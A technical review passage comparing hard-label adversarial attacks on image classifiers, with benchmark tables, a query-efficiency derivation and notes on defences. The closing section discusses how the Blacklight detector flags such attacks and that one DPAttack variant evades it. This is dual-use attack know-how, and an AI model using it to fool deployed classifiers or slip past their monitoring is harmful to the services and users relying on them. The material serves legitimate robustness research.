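- Reza and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained ResNet50 for ImageNet with 200 images and 200 targeted pairs. CGBA and CGBA-H clearly outperformed the other attacks in the untargeted test and also worked well in the targeted one. The researchers suggest that an attack guided by the normal benefits from a flatter boundary.
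- Ma and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on four defended CIFAR-10 networks. The semi-ellipsoid version of Tangent Attack beat the hemisphere version on two networks with adversarial training, one of them using a variant called TRADES, which they attribute to a more curved boundary.

Neither test measures the boundary. CGBA also beats its rivals on undefended networks, so its win on defended networks is weak evidence about flatness. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, the semi-ellipsoid had the same advantage on two networks whose only defense is compressing the input image, where robust overfitting does not occur.

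Sun's estimates for targeted attacks are more direct evidence. On ImageNet, at distortions between 30 and 40, the mean log curvature was 3.24 for the standard network and between 0.17 and 0.80 for three adversarially trained ones, so the standard network's boundary was roughly 11 to 22 times as curved. One of the three comes from the same software library as the network that Reza and colleagues attacked. Seven adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks also had lower curvature than the standard one in every distortion range. One of these was trained with the method of the 2021 paper that Ma and colleagues cite.

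Part of the difference may come from comparing networks at equal distortion. The closest adversarial image is further away for a robust network, so at a given distortion the attack is nearer its end, where relative curvature is lower. This effect could be large on CIFAR-10, where the standard network's mean log at distortions below 1 is −1.66, about the same as for several robust networks at distortions between 1 and 2. It can't account for the whole gap on ImageNet, where the standard network still has a mean log of 2.23 at distortions below 10.

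Robust overfitting may still raise the curvature. As a network overfits during adversarial training, its boundary could become more curved than it was earlier but stay flatter than the boundary of a network trained without adversarial examples. Sun measured only finished networks, so the data can't show whether this happens.

Sun also links lower curvature to greater robustness among the defended networks, but the two rankings don't always match. Of three CIFAR-10 networks trained against changes of limited Euclidean length, the most robust kept 83.7 per cent accuracy under attack and the next kept 78.8 per cent, yet the second had a flatter boundary than the first in every range. Networks trained with random noise for a defence called randomised smoothing also had flatter boundaries than standard ones, so the effect isn't specific to adversarial training.

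Defended networks are hard to attack even though their boundaries are flatter, because those boundaries are also further away. Yuan and colleagues ran targeted attacks on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks that Ma and colleagues had released, allowing each pixel value to change by up to 0.03. Within 5,000 queries, Tangent Attack succeeded on 1.3 per cent of images against ordinary adversarial training and 0.7 per cent against TRADES, compared with 51 per cent on an undefended network. GuidedRay did best, at 5.7 per cent on both defended networks, compared with 81 per cent on the undefended one. More queries hardly helped HopSkipJump, whose success rate against ordinary adversarial training rose only from 0.9 to 1.2 per cent between 500 and 5,000 queries.

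## Query counts compared with attacks that estimate gradients

Benchmarks of untargeted attacks show whether it is better to use queries to estimate the normal to the decision boundary or to try more planes. They also include HopSkipJump, QEBA and GeoDA, which estimate the normal but search only along straight lines.

| Attack | Estimates the normal | What determines the plane | Path searched | Returns to the boundary at each step |
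|---|---|---|---|---|
| SurFree | no | random smooth direction | circle | yes |
| Triangle Attack | no | random low-frequency line | a few points on an arc close to the circle | no |
| HopSkipJump, QEBA | yes | estimated normal | step along the normal, then a line to the source image | yes |
| GeoDA | yes | no plane, only the estimated normal | line from the source image along the normal | yes |
| Tangent Attack | yes | estimated normal | point on the circle, then a line to the source image | yes |
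| CGBA | yes | estimated normal | circle | yes |
| CGBA-H | yes | estimated normal | point on the circle, then a line to the source image | yes |
| CDBA | yes | estimated normal | circle, then a path that follows the boundary's bend | yes |

None of the benchmarks below includes CDBA.

### SurFree's lead at small budgets

Maho and colleagues attacked ResNet18 with 350 ImageNet images and started every attack from the same adversarial image. The table gives the percentage of images that each attack brought under a distortion limit.

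| Limit | Queries | SurFree | QEBA | GeoDA | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 500 | 90 | 71 | 79 | 56 |
| 10 | 500 | 44 | 32 | 25 | 13 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 57 | 46 | 52 | 23 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 73 | 69 | 70 | 40 |
| 5 | 500 | 23 | 17 | 14 | 7 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 31 | 30 | 21 | 9 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 50 | 47 | 39 | 13 |

SurFree did best in every row, but its lead shrank as the query budget grew. At a distortion limit of 10, it was 12 percentage points ahead of the next attack after 500 queries and 3 points (about ten images) ahead after 2,000. Its mean distortion fell much faster than the others' over roughly the first 750 queries, but QEBA overtook it at about 3,750 queries.

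At 10,000 queries, the means were 2.09 for QEBA, 2.72 for SurFree, 3.48 for a version of HopSkipJump that starts with 10 probes instead of 100, and 4.63 for GeoDA. SurFree still had a lower mean than two of the three attacks that estimate the normal, at a budget far above the one its designers intended.

Earlier papers plotted distortion against the number of iterations, which made gradient estimates seem to need fewer queries than they do. An iteration with 500 probes has the same width on such a plot as one with 100, so the plot hides the plateaus that appear when distortion is plotted against queries.

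Some of SurFree's lead comes from its 8×8 block patterns. When Maho and colleagues gave it the whole-image transform that QEBA and GeoDA use, it led for only about 800 queries. QEBA could also draw its probes from the block transform, but the benchmark doesn't include that version. The results between 800 and 3,750 queries may therefore depend more on the patterns than on whether an attack estimates gradients. But the patterns can't explain the result on MNIST, where the attacks worked on raw pixels and SurFree led for about 5,000 queries.

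### Triangle Attack at 1,000 queries, and a hybrid

Wang and colleagues compared the attacks on five ImageNet networks, with 200 images per network and 1,000 queries per image. These are the percentages of images for which each attack found an adversarial example with an RMSE under 0.01.

| Attack | Estimates the normal | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-101 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
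| Triangle Attack | no | 44.5 | 30.0 | 51.5 | 40.0 | 43.5 |
| SurFree | no | 39.5 | 24.5 | 36.0 | 27.0 | 29.0 |
| GeoDA | yes | 35.0 | 23.5 | 30.5 | 22.0 | 27.5 |
| HopSkipJump | yes | 13.0 | 4.0 | 12.5 | 12.0 | 10.5 |

Triangle Attack and SurFree, which never estimate a normal, took the first two places on every network. QEBA's success rates ranged from 17.0 to 34.5 per cent. At the looser limit of 0.05, Triangle Attack still led on every network, but GeoDA beat SurFree on four of the five, for example by 84.5 to 78.0 per cent on DenseNet-121. Estimating a normal can therefore help within 1,000 queries if the attacker accepts a more visible change.

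Triangle Attack later stalls, and Wang and colleagues get around this with a hybrid that runs Triangle Attack for 2,000 queries and then switches to QEBA's gradient estimates. At an RMSE of 0.01, the hybrid succeeded on 95 per cent of images with 7,000 queries, while the best existing attack reached 92 per cent with 9,000. Triangle Attack alone never reached 60 per cent.

The hybrid shows that searching along random planes can provide a useful starting point for an attack that estimates the normal. It's unclear whether triangles are the best choice for this first stage, because Wang and colleagues report no run that used SurFree for the first 2,000 queries. They also don't report other switching points, so an earlier switch might save more queries.

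### CGBA at larger budgets

Reza and colleagues ran the widest comparison of the geometric attacks, with 1,000 images per network. The table gives median distortions at 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 queries.

| Attack | Estimates the normal | ResNet50 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SurFree | no | 8.44 / 2.65 / 0.97 | 6.01 / 1.96 / 0.82 |
| Triangle Attack | no | 6.26 / 5.39 / 4.73 | 7.42 / 4.95 / 4.20 |
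| HopSkipJump | yes | 13.42 / 3.76 / 1.79 | 8.58 / 2.54 / 1.29 |
| GeoDA | yes | 8.41 / 3.54 / 2.20 | 5.74 / 2.49 / 1.63 |
| Tangent Attack | yes | 13.98 / 3.77 / 1.70 | 8.44 / 2.57 / 1.30 |
| CGBA | yes | 6.03 / 1.44 / 0.59 | 3.99 / 1.08 / 0.50 |
| CGBA-H | yes | 5.78 / 1.51 / 0.62 | 3.93 / 1.17 / 0.54 |

CGBA needed about half as many queries as SurFree for the same result. On ResNet50, it reached 2.55 after 2,500 queries, slightly better than SurFree after 5,000. After 5,000 queries it reached 1.44, better than SurFree's 1.58 after 10,000. On VGG16, it took 7,500 queries to match SurFree's result after 20,000.

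Reza and colleagues also measured the area under the curve of median distortion against queries, up to 20,000 queries. A smaller area means lower distortion on average over the attack. CGBA's area was 30 to 34 per cent smaller than SurFree's on all four networks they tested, including ResNet101 and a vision transformer. SurFree's area was 30 to 38 per cent smaller than HopSkipJump's.

In these results, neither the attacks that estimate a normal nor those that don't were consistently better. SurFree beat HopSkipJump and Tangent Attack at every budget in the table, and it beat GeoDA from 2,500 queries onwards. At 1,000 queries, Triangle Attack nearly matched CGBA on ResNet50 but was behind SurFree and GeoDA on VGG16. Wang and colleagues found the opposite order on VGG16 at the same budget.

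The comparison leaves out QEBA, the only attack that had overtaken SurFree by 10,000 queries in the earlier benchmark. Its medians also start at 1,000 queries, above the range where SurFree had its clearest lead.

### Is an estimate worth its queries?

Maho and colleagues argued that an attacker does better by not using queries to estimate the gradient, but Reza and colleagues say that CGBA refutes this. The earlier flat-boundary comparison of a 30-probe CGBA plane with random planes favoured estimating the gradient. Extending that comparison to other batch sizes shows when an estimate is worth the queries it uses. This calculation doesn't come from any of the papers.

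Let $A = N^\top u$ be the cosine of the angle between the normal $N$ and the direction $u$ from the source image to the boundary point. As before, fully searching a random plane adds about $1/m$ to $A^2$ if the normal is spread evenly over $m$ dimensions and $A$ is still small.

Now suppose that the attacker estimates the normal with $B$ probes $u_1, \dots, u_B$ of length 1, all perpendicular to one another. Each label gives the sign of $N^\top u_i$, so the cosine between the estimate and the true normal is

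$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{B}}\sum_{i=1}^{B} |N^\top u_i|.$$

Squaring the sum gives $B$ squares, which average $1/m$ each, and $B(B-1)$ products of different terms, which average $2/(\pi m)$ each. After division by $B$, the average squared cosine is

$$\frac{1}{m}\left[1 + \frac{2}{\pi}(B-1)\right].$$

*Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proves the same formula for a gradient estimate built from signs. When $B$ is large but far below $m$, its value is about $2B/(\pi m)$. With one probe, the value is $1/m$, as for a random direction, because the attacker learns only which side to search from a single label.

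The table combines these gains with the number of queries needed to search the plane. It assumes 6 to 10 queries for a random plane, as in SurFree, and 20 for the search after a gradient estimate, about as many as CGBA's arc search takes.

| Choice of plane | Queries per plane | Average gain in $A^2$, in units of $1/m$ | Gain per 100 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 10-query search | 10 | 1 | 10 |
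| Random, 6-query search | 6 | 1 | 17 |
| 5 probes | 25 | 3.5 | 14 |
| 30 probes | 50 | 19.5 | 39 |
| 100 probes | 120 | 64 | 53 |

A gradient estimate from five probes uses queries about as efficiently as random planes do. An estimate from 30 probes is two to four times as efficient, because a batch needs only one search however many probes it contains.

That search takes more queries after an estimate because the next batch of probes must start very close to the boundary. CGBA's probes typically move the image by only 0.0002 along the normal. If the starting point were much further than that from the boundary, every probe would return the same label and the estimate would be useless. CGBA therefore continues its bisection down to 0.0001, while SurFree can stop at 1 per cent of the distortion.

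The calculation leaves out several things that favour SurFree:

- **Curvature.** An estimate describes the boundary at one point and goes out of date as the image moves. The table suggests that larger batches are always better, yet Ma and colleagues generally got better results in targeted attacks when they started with fewer than 100 probes.
- **Timing.** A batch brings no improvement until it is complete. After 100 queries, an attack with 100 probes has only an estimate, whereas SurFree has already searched ten or more planes.
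- **Incomplete searches.** The calculation assumes that the attacker finds the best point in the plane. CGBA does this on a flat boundary, but HopSkipJump doesn't.

The assumption of an even spread matters most when the attacks draw from different patterns. By this calculation, HopSkipJump with 100 probes in the full pixel space should gain 1.6 to 2.7 times as fast as SurFree with half of the DCT coefficients, but SurFree gained faster in the benchmark on ResNet18. Smooth patterns probably contain much more of the normal than they would if it were evenly spread. Without them, SurFree might have had little or no lead over HopSkipJump. With raw pixel patterns, SurFree's mean distortion after 1,000 queries was 17.20, while HopSkipJump had brought the distortion below 10 for 23 per cent of images and below 30 for 88 per cent after the same number of queries.

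SurFree's claim therefore holds against the attacks tested in its paper, for budgets up to a few thousand queries, but not in general. From 2,500 queries onwards, CGBA did better than SurFree even when both attacks had the same number of low-frequency dimensions.

### A ray-search benchmark from December 2025

Ray-search attacks minimise $f(\theta)$, the distance from the source image to the boundary in direction $\theta$. The attacker changes $\theta$ slightly and submits the image at the old distance in the new direction. If that image is adversarial, the boundary is closer in the new direction. Most of these attacks use many such tests to estimate the gradient of $f$, so they belong with the attacks that estimate gradients.

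ARS-OPT, the attack of Xu and colleagues, adds momentum by estimating the gradient at a point slightly ahead, which it finds by mixing the current direction with the accumulated earlier steps. If $f$ is smooth and convex, an idealised version of the attack shrinks the gap to the best distance at a rate of $1/T^2$ over $T$ iterations. The proved rate for Sign-OPT, an older ray-search attack, is $(\ln T)/T$.

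The researchers attacked two ImageNet networks using 1,000 images. The table gives mean distortions for untargeted attacks at 2,000, 4,000 and 10,000 queries. ARS-OPT-S is the version that draws its probes from 9,408 dimensions. Swin is a vision transformer.

| Attack | Estimates a gradient | Reduced dimensions | Inception-v4 | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SurFree | no | no | 38.48 / 26.35 / 13.82 | 34.28 / 23.58 / 13.06 |
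| HopSkipJump | yes | no | 44.53 / 26.31 / 11.65 | 45.86 / 27.32 / 10.64 |
| Tangent Attack | yes | no | 42.23 / 25.86 / 11.69 | 46.73 / 27.85 / 10.51 |
| QEBA | yes | yes | 16.54 / 8.08 / 3.66 | 31.11 / 16.99 / 7.02 |
| CGBA-H | yes | yes | 15.12 / 7.83 / 4.10 | 29.24 / 17.01 / 7.81 |
| ARS-OPT-S | yes | yes | 25.02 / 10.38 / 3.92 | 23.04 / 10.61 / 3.99 |

The first three rows come closest to a fair test of SurFree's claim on large images, because none of these attacks uses dimension reduction. SurFree is ahead of both rivals at 2,000 queries. The rivals catch up at around 4,000 queries on Inception-v4 and just before 6,000 on Swin, and they are clearly better by 10,000. Skipping gradient estimation saves queries early on but gives worse results at larger query budgets.

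Xu and colleagues ran SurFree without the smooth patterns that the SurFree paper recommends, so its much larger deficit against QEBA and CGBA-H is weak evidence about the effect of gradient estimates.

QEBA and CGBA-H perform similarly throughout, even though QEBA still uses HopSkipJump's straight step. CGBA-H is 6 to 9 per cent better than QEBA at 2,000 queries and 11 to 12 per cent worse at 10,000. Much of the lead that CGBA and CGBA-H had over HopSkipJump in the tests by Reza and colleagues may therefore come from low-frequency probes, and less of it from the search along the circle. This comparison does not include CGBA, the variant meant for untargeted attacks. On ResNet50, CGBA was about 5 per cent better than CGBA-H at 10,000 queries, and a similar improvement here would not quite close the gap with QEBA.

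Momentum helped most on Swin, where ARS-OPT-S finished with just over half the distortion of the other attacks with reduced dimensions. On Inception-v4, ARS-OPT-S was well behind QEBA and CGBA-H at 2,000 queries and only caught up near the end. Another variant, PARS-OPT, reached a distortion of 9.91 on Inception-v4 after 2,000 queries, but it uses gradients from two other trained networks, which a pure hard-label attacker doesn't have.

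### Very small budgets: a benchmark from January 2026

Liu and colleagues compared attacks by Euclidean distance at budgets from 100 to 5,000 queries. Their attack, DPAttack, searches along rays and does not use batches of queries to estimate gradients. Like GuidedRay, it changes every pixel value by the same amount and improves the direction by flipping the signs of these changes in blocks. The table gives the percentage of 200 ImageNet images for which each attack reached a distortion below 5 within 100, 1,000 and 5,000 queries.

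| Attack | Estimates the normal | ResNet-50 | ViT-B-32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SurFree | no | 8.5 / 26.0 / 52.0 | 5.5 / 19.5 / 47.0 |
| HopSkipJump | yes | 5.5 / 9.5 / 10.0 | 3.5 / 11.5 / 29.5 |
| Tangent Attack | yes | 8.0 / 25.0 / 61.5 | 6.5 / 22.0 / 55.5 |
| CGBA | yes | 9.0 / 18.0 / 34.0 | 7.5 / 27.0 / 52.5 |
| DPAttack | no | 18.0 / 44.5 / 63.5 | 18.5 / 38.5 / 62.0 |

The shape of the search path hardly matters at 100 queries. SurFree, Tangent Attack and CGBA are within two percentage points of one another on each network at that point, a difference of at most four images.

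The starting point matters much more. DPAttack derives its first direction from the frequency statistics of the source image, without using any queries. On ResNet-50, this direction met the boundary at an average distance of 28.9, compared with 49.4 for Gaussian noise. The geometric attacks could start from the same kind of image, but the benchmark doesn't include that setup.

The results at 5,000 queries are harder to believe. Reza and colleagues measured a median of 1.44 for CGBA on ResNet50 at this budget, so at least half of their images were at or under 1.44. In this benchmark, CGBA brought only 34 per cent of images under 5. HopSkipJump's 10 per cent also conflicts with its earlier median of 3.76. It is far below Tangent Attack's 61.5 per cent too, although the two attacks differ only in the step after the gradient estimate and had nearly equal untargeted results in three other benchmarks.

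Liu and colleagues tuned the number of probes per batch for HopSkipJump and Tangent Attack because the default of 100 produced no successes with fewer than 100 queries. A batch size that suits 100 queries may be a poor choice for 5,000, but this doesn't explain why only one of the two attacks did so badly. Different network weights could explain part of the gap, as with Khine and colleagues' weak CGBA result.

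### How comparable the benchmarks are

Mahmood, Rathbun and colleagues note in their survey that papers on new attacks often leave out other leading methods, and that success rates from different papers are comparable only if the attackers faced the same constraints. The benchmarks here support both points. In each, the researchers' own attack did best at the budgets they emphasised.

Results also vary between papers that appear to use the same setting. On ResNet-18 with 1,000 queries, Wang and colleagues report success rates of 36.0 per cent for SurFree, 30.5 for GeoDA and 12.5 for HopSkipJump at an RMSE of 0.01 (a distortion of 3.9). Maho and colleagues found lower rates of 31, 21 and 9 per cent, even though their distortion limit of 5 was easier to meet. Both studies rank the three attacks in the same order, so the ranking is more reliable than the success rates.

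Two papers with a shared author report HopSkipJump results that differ by a similar amount. On Inception-v4 at 10,000 queries, Ma and colleagues measured a mean of 8.91 and Xu and colleagues measured 11.65, with 1,000 images each. Tangent Attack's mean differed by about the same factor, so Xu and colleagues' images or starting points may have been harder. A gap of 30 per cent between attacks from different papers can therefore arise even when neither attack is better.

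The attacks search different subspaces even within a single benchmark. Maho and colleagues ran HopSkipJump on pixels, QEBA with a quarter of the whole-image coefficients and GeoDA with 5,625 of them. Reza and colleagues ran SurFree in 37,632 dimensions and CGBA in 9,408. Each setting was the default or the best known for that attack, so the comparison is fair for someone choosing among finished attacks, but the different subspaces make it hard to tell which component of an attack saves queries.

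Attacks can rank differently by mean distortion than by median distortion. If an attack reaches a distortion of 1 on nine images out of ten and gets stuck at 20 on the tenth, its median is 1 and its mean is 2.9. This may matter for QEBA, because Maho and colleagues observed that its images often kept the wrong label of the random starting point, such as "stingray", and sometimes settled in a local minimum far from the best solution. A median would hide such failures if they affected fewer than half of the images.

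Average query counts can also mislead if they cover only successful attacks. In the results of Liu and colleagues on ResNet-50 with up to 5,000 queries, HopSkipJump averaged 884 queries and Tangent Attack 1,347. However, HopSkipJump succeeded on 10 per cent of the images and Tangent Attack on 61.5 per cent, so the average for Tangent Attack includes many difficult images that HopSkipJump failed on.

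Image size affects comparisons of Euclidean distance but not of RMSE. A 299 by 299 pixel image has almost 1.8 times as many pixel values as a 224 by 224 image, so the same change per pixel gives a Euclidean distance that is a third larger.

### What a query count leaves out

Most benchmarks let the attacker submit pixel values with many decimal places. CGBA's probes change each value by about 0.0002 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about a twentieth of one 8-bit grey level. A service that accepts only 8-bit images would round away most of these changes. The attacker would then need larger probes, which measure a curved boundary less accurately. SurFree's steps are much larger at first, but they also shrink below one grey level as the attack converges.

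Ranking attacks by waiting time instead of query count can also reverse their order. The probes in a batch don't depend on one another's answers, so an attacker can send them all at once. CGBA completes about eleven iterations in its first 1,000 queries. Each iteration has one batch and around 20 queries that must be sent one after another, so CGBA waits for an answer roughly 230 times. SurFree chooses almost every query based on the previous answer and may wait close to 1,000 times. CGBA's advantage shrinks if the service limits requests per minute.

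Some queries can also hurt the attacker more than others. In the setting of Salmani and colleagues, a query that gets the image flagged is far worse for the attacker than an ordinary one.

Some services may watch for the long run of nearly identical images that all these attacks produce. Blacklight, a defence of this kind, stores a compact fingerprint of each query and raises an alarm when too many recent fingerprints match. Liu and colleagues tested Blacklight on a vision transformer with up to 100 queries per image. It detected HopSkipJump on every image, after about 9 queries.

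Blacklight can also catch attacks that don't estimate gradients. It detected two older attacks, which only flip signs, after about 2 and 5 queries. The test didn't include SurFree or Triangle Attack, but their queries within a plane also resemble one another, so a similar result seems likely. However, Liu and colleagues built a version of DPAttack that Blacklight never flagged. For attacks that Blacklight does recognise this early, the difference between 1,000 and 10,000 queries no longer matters, since HopSkipJump needs 26 queries just to locate its first boundary point on an ImageNet picture.
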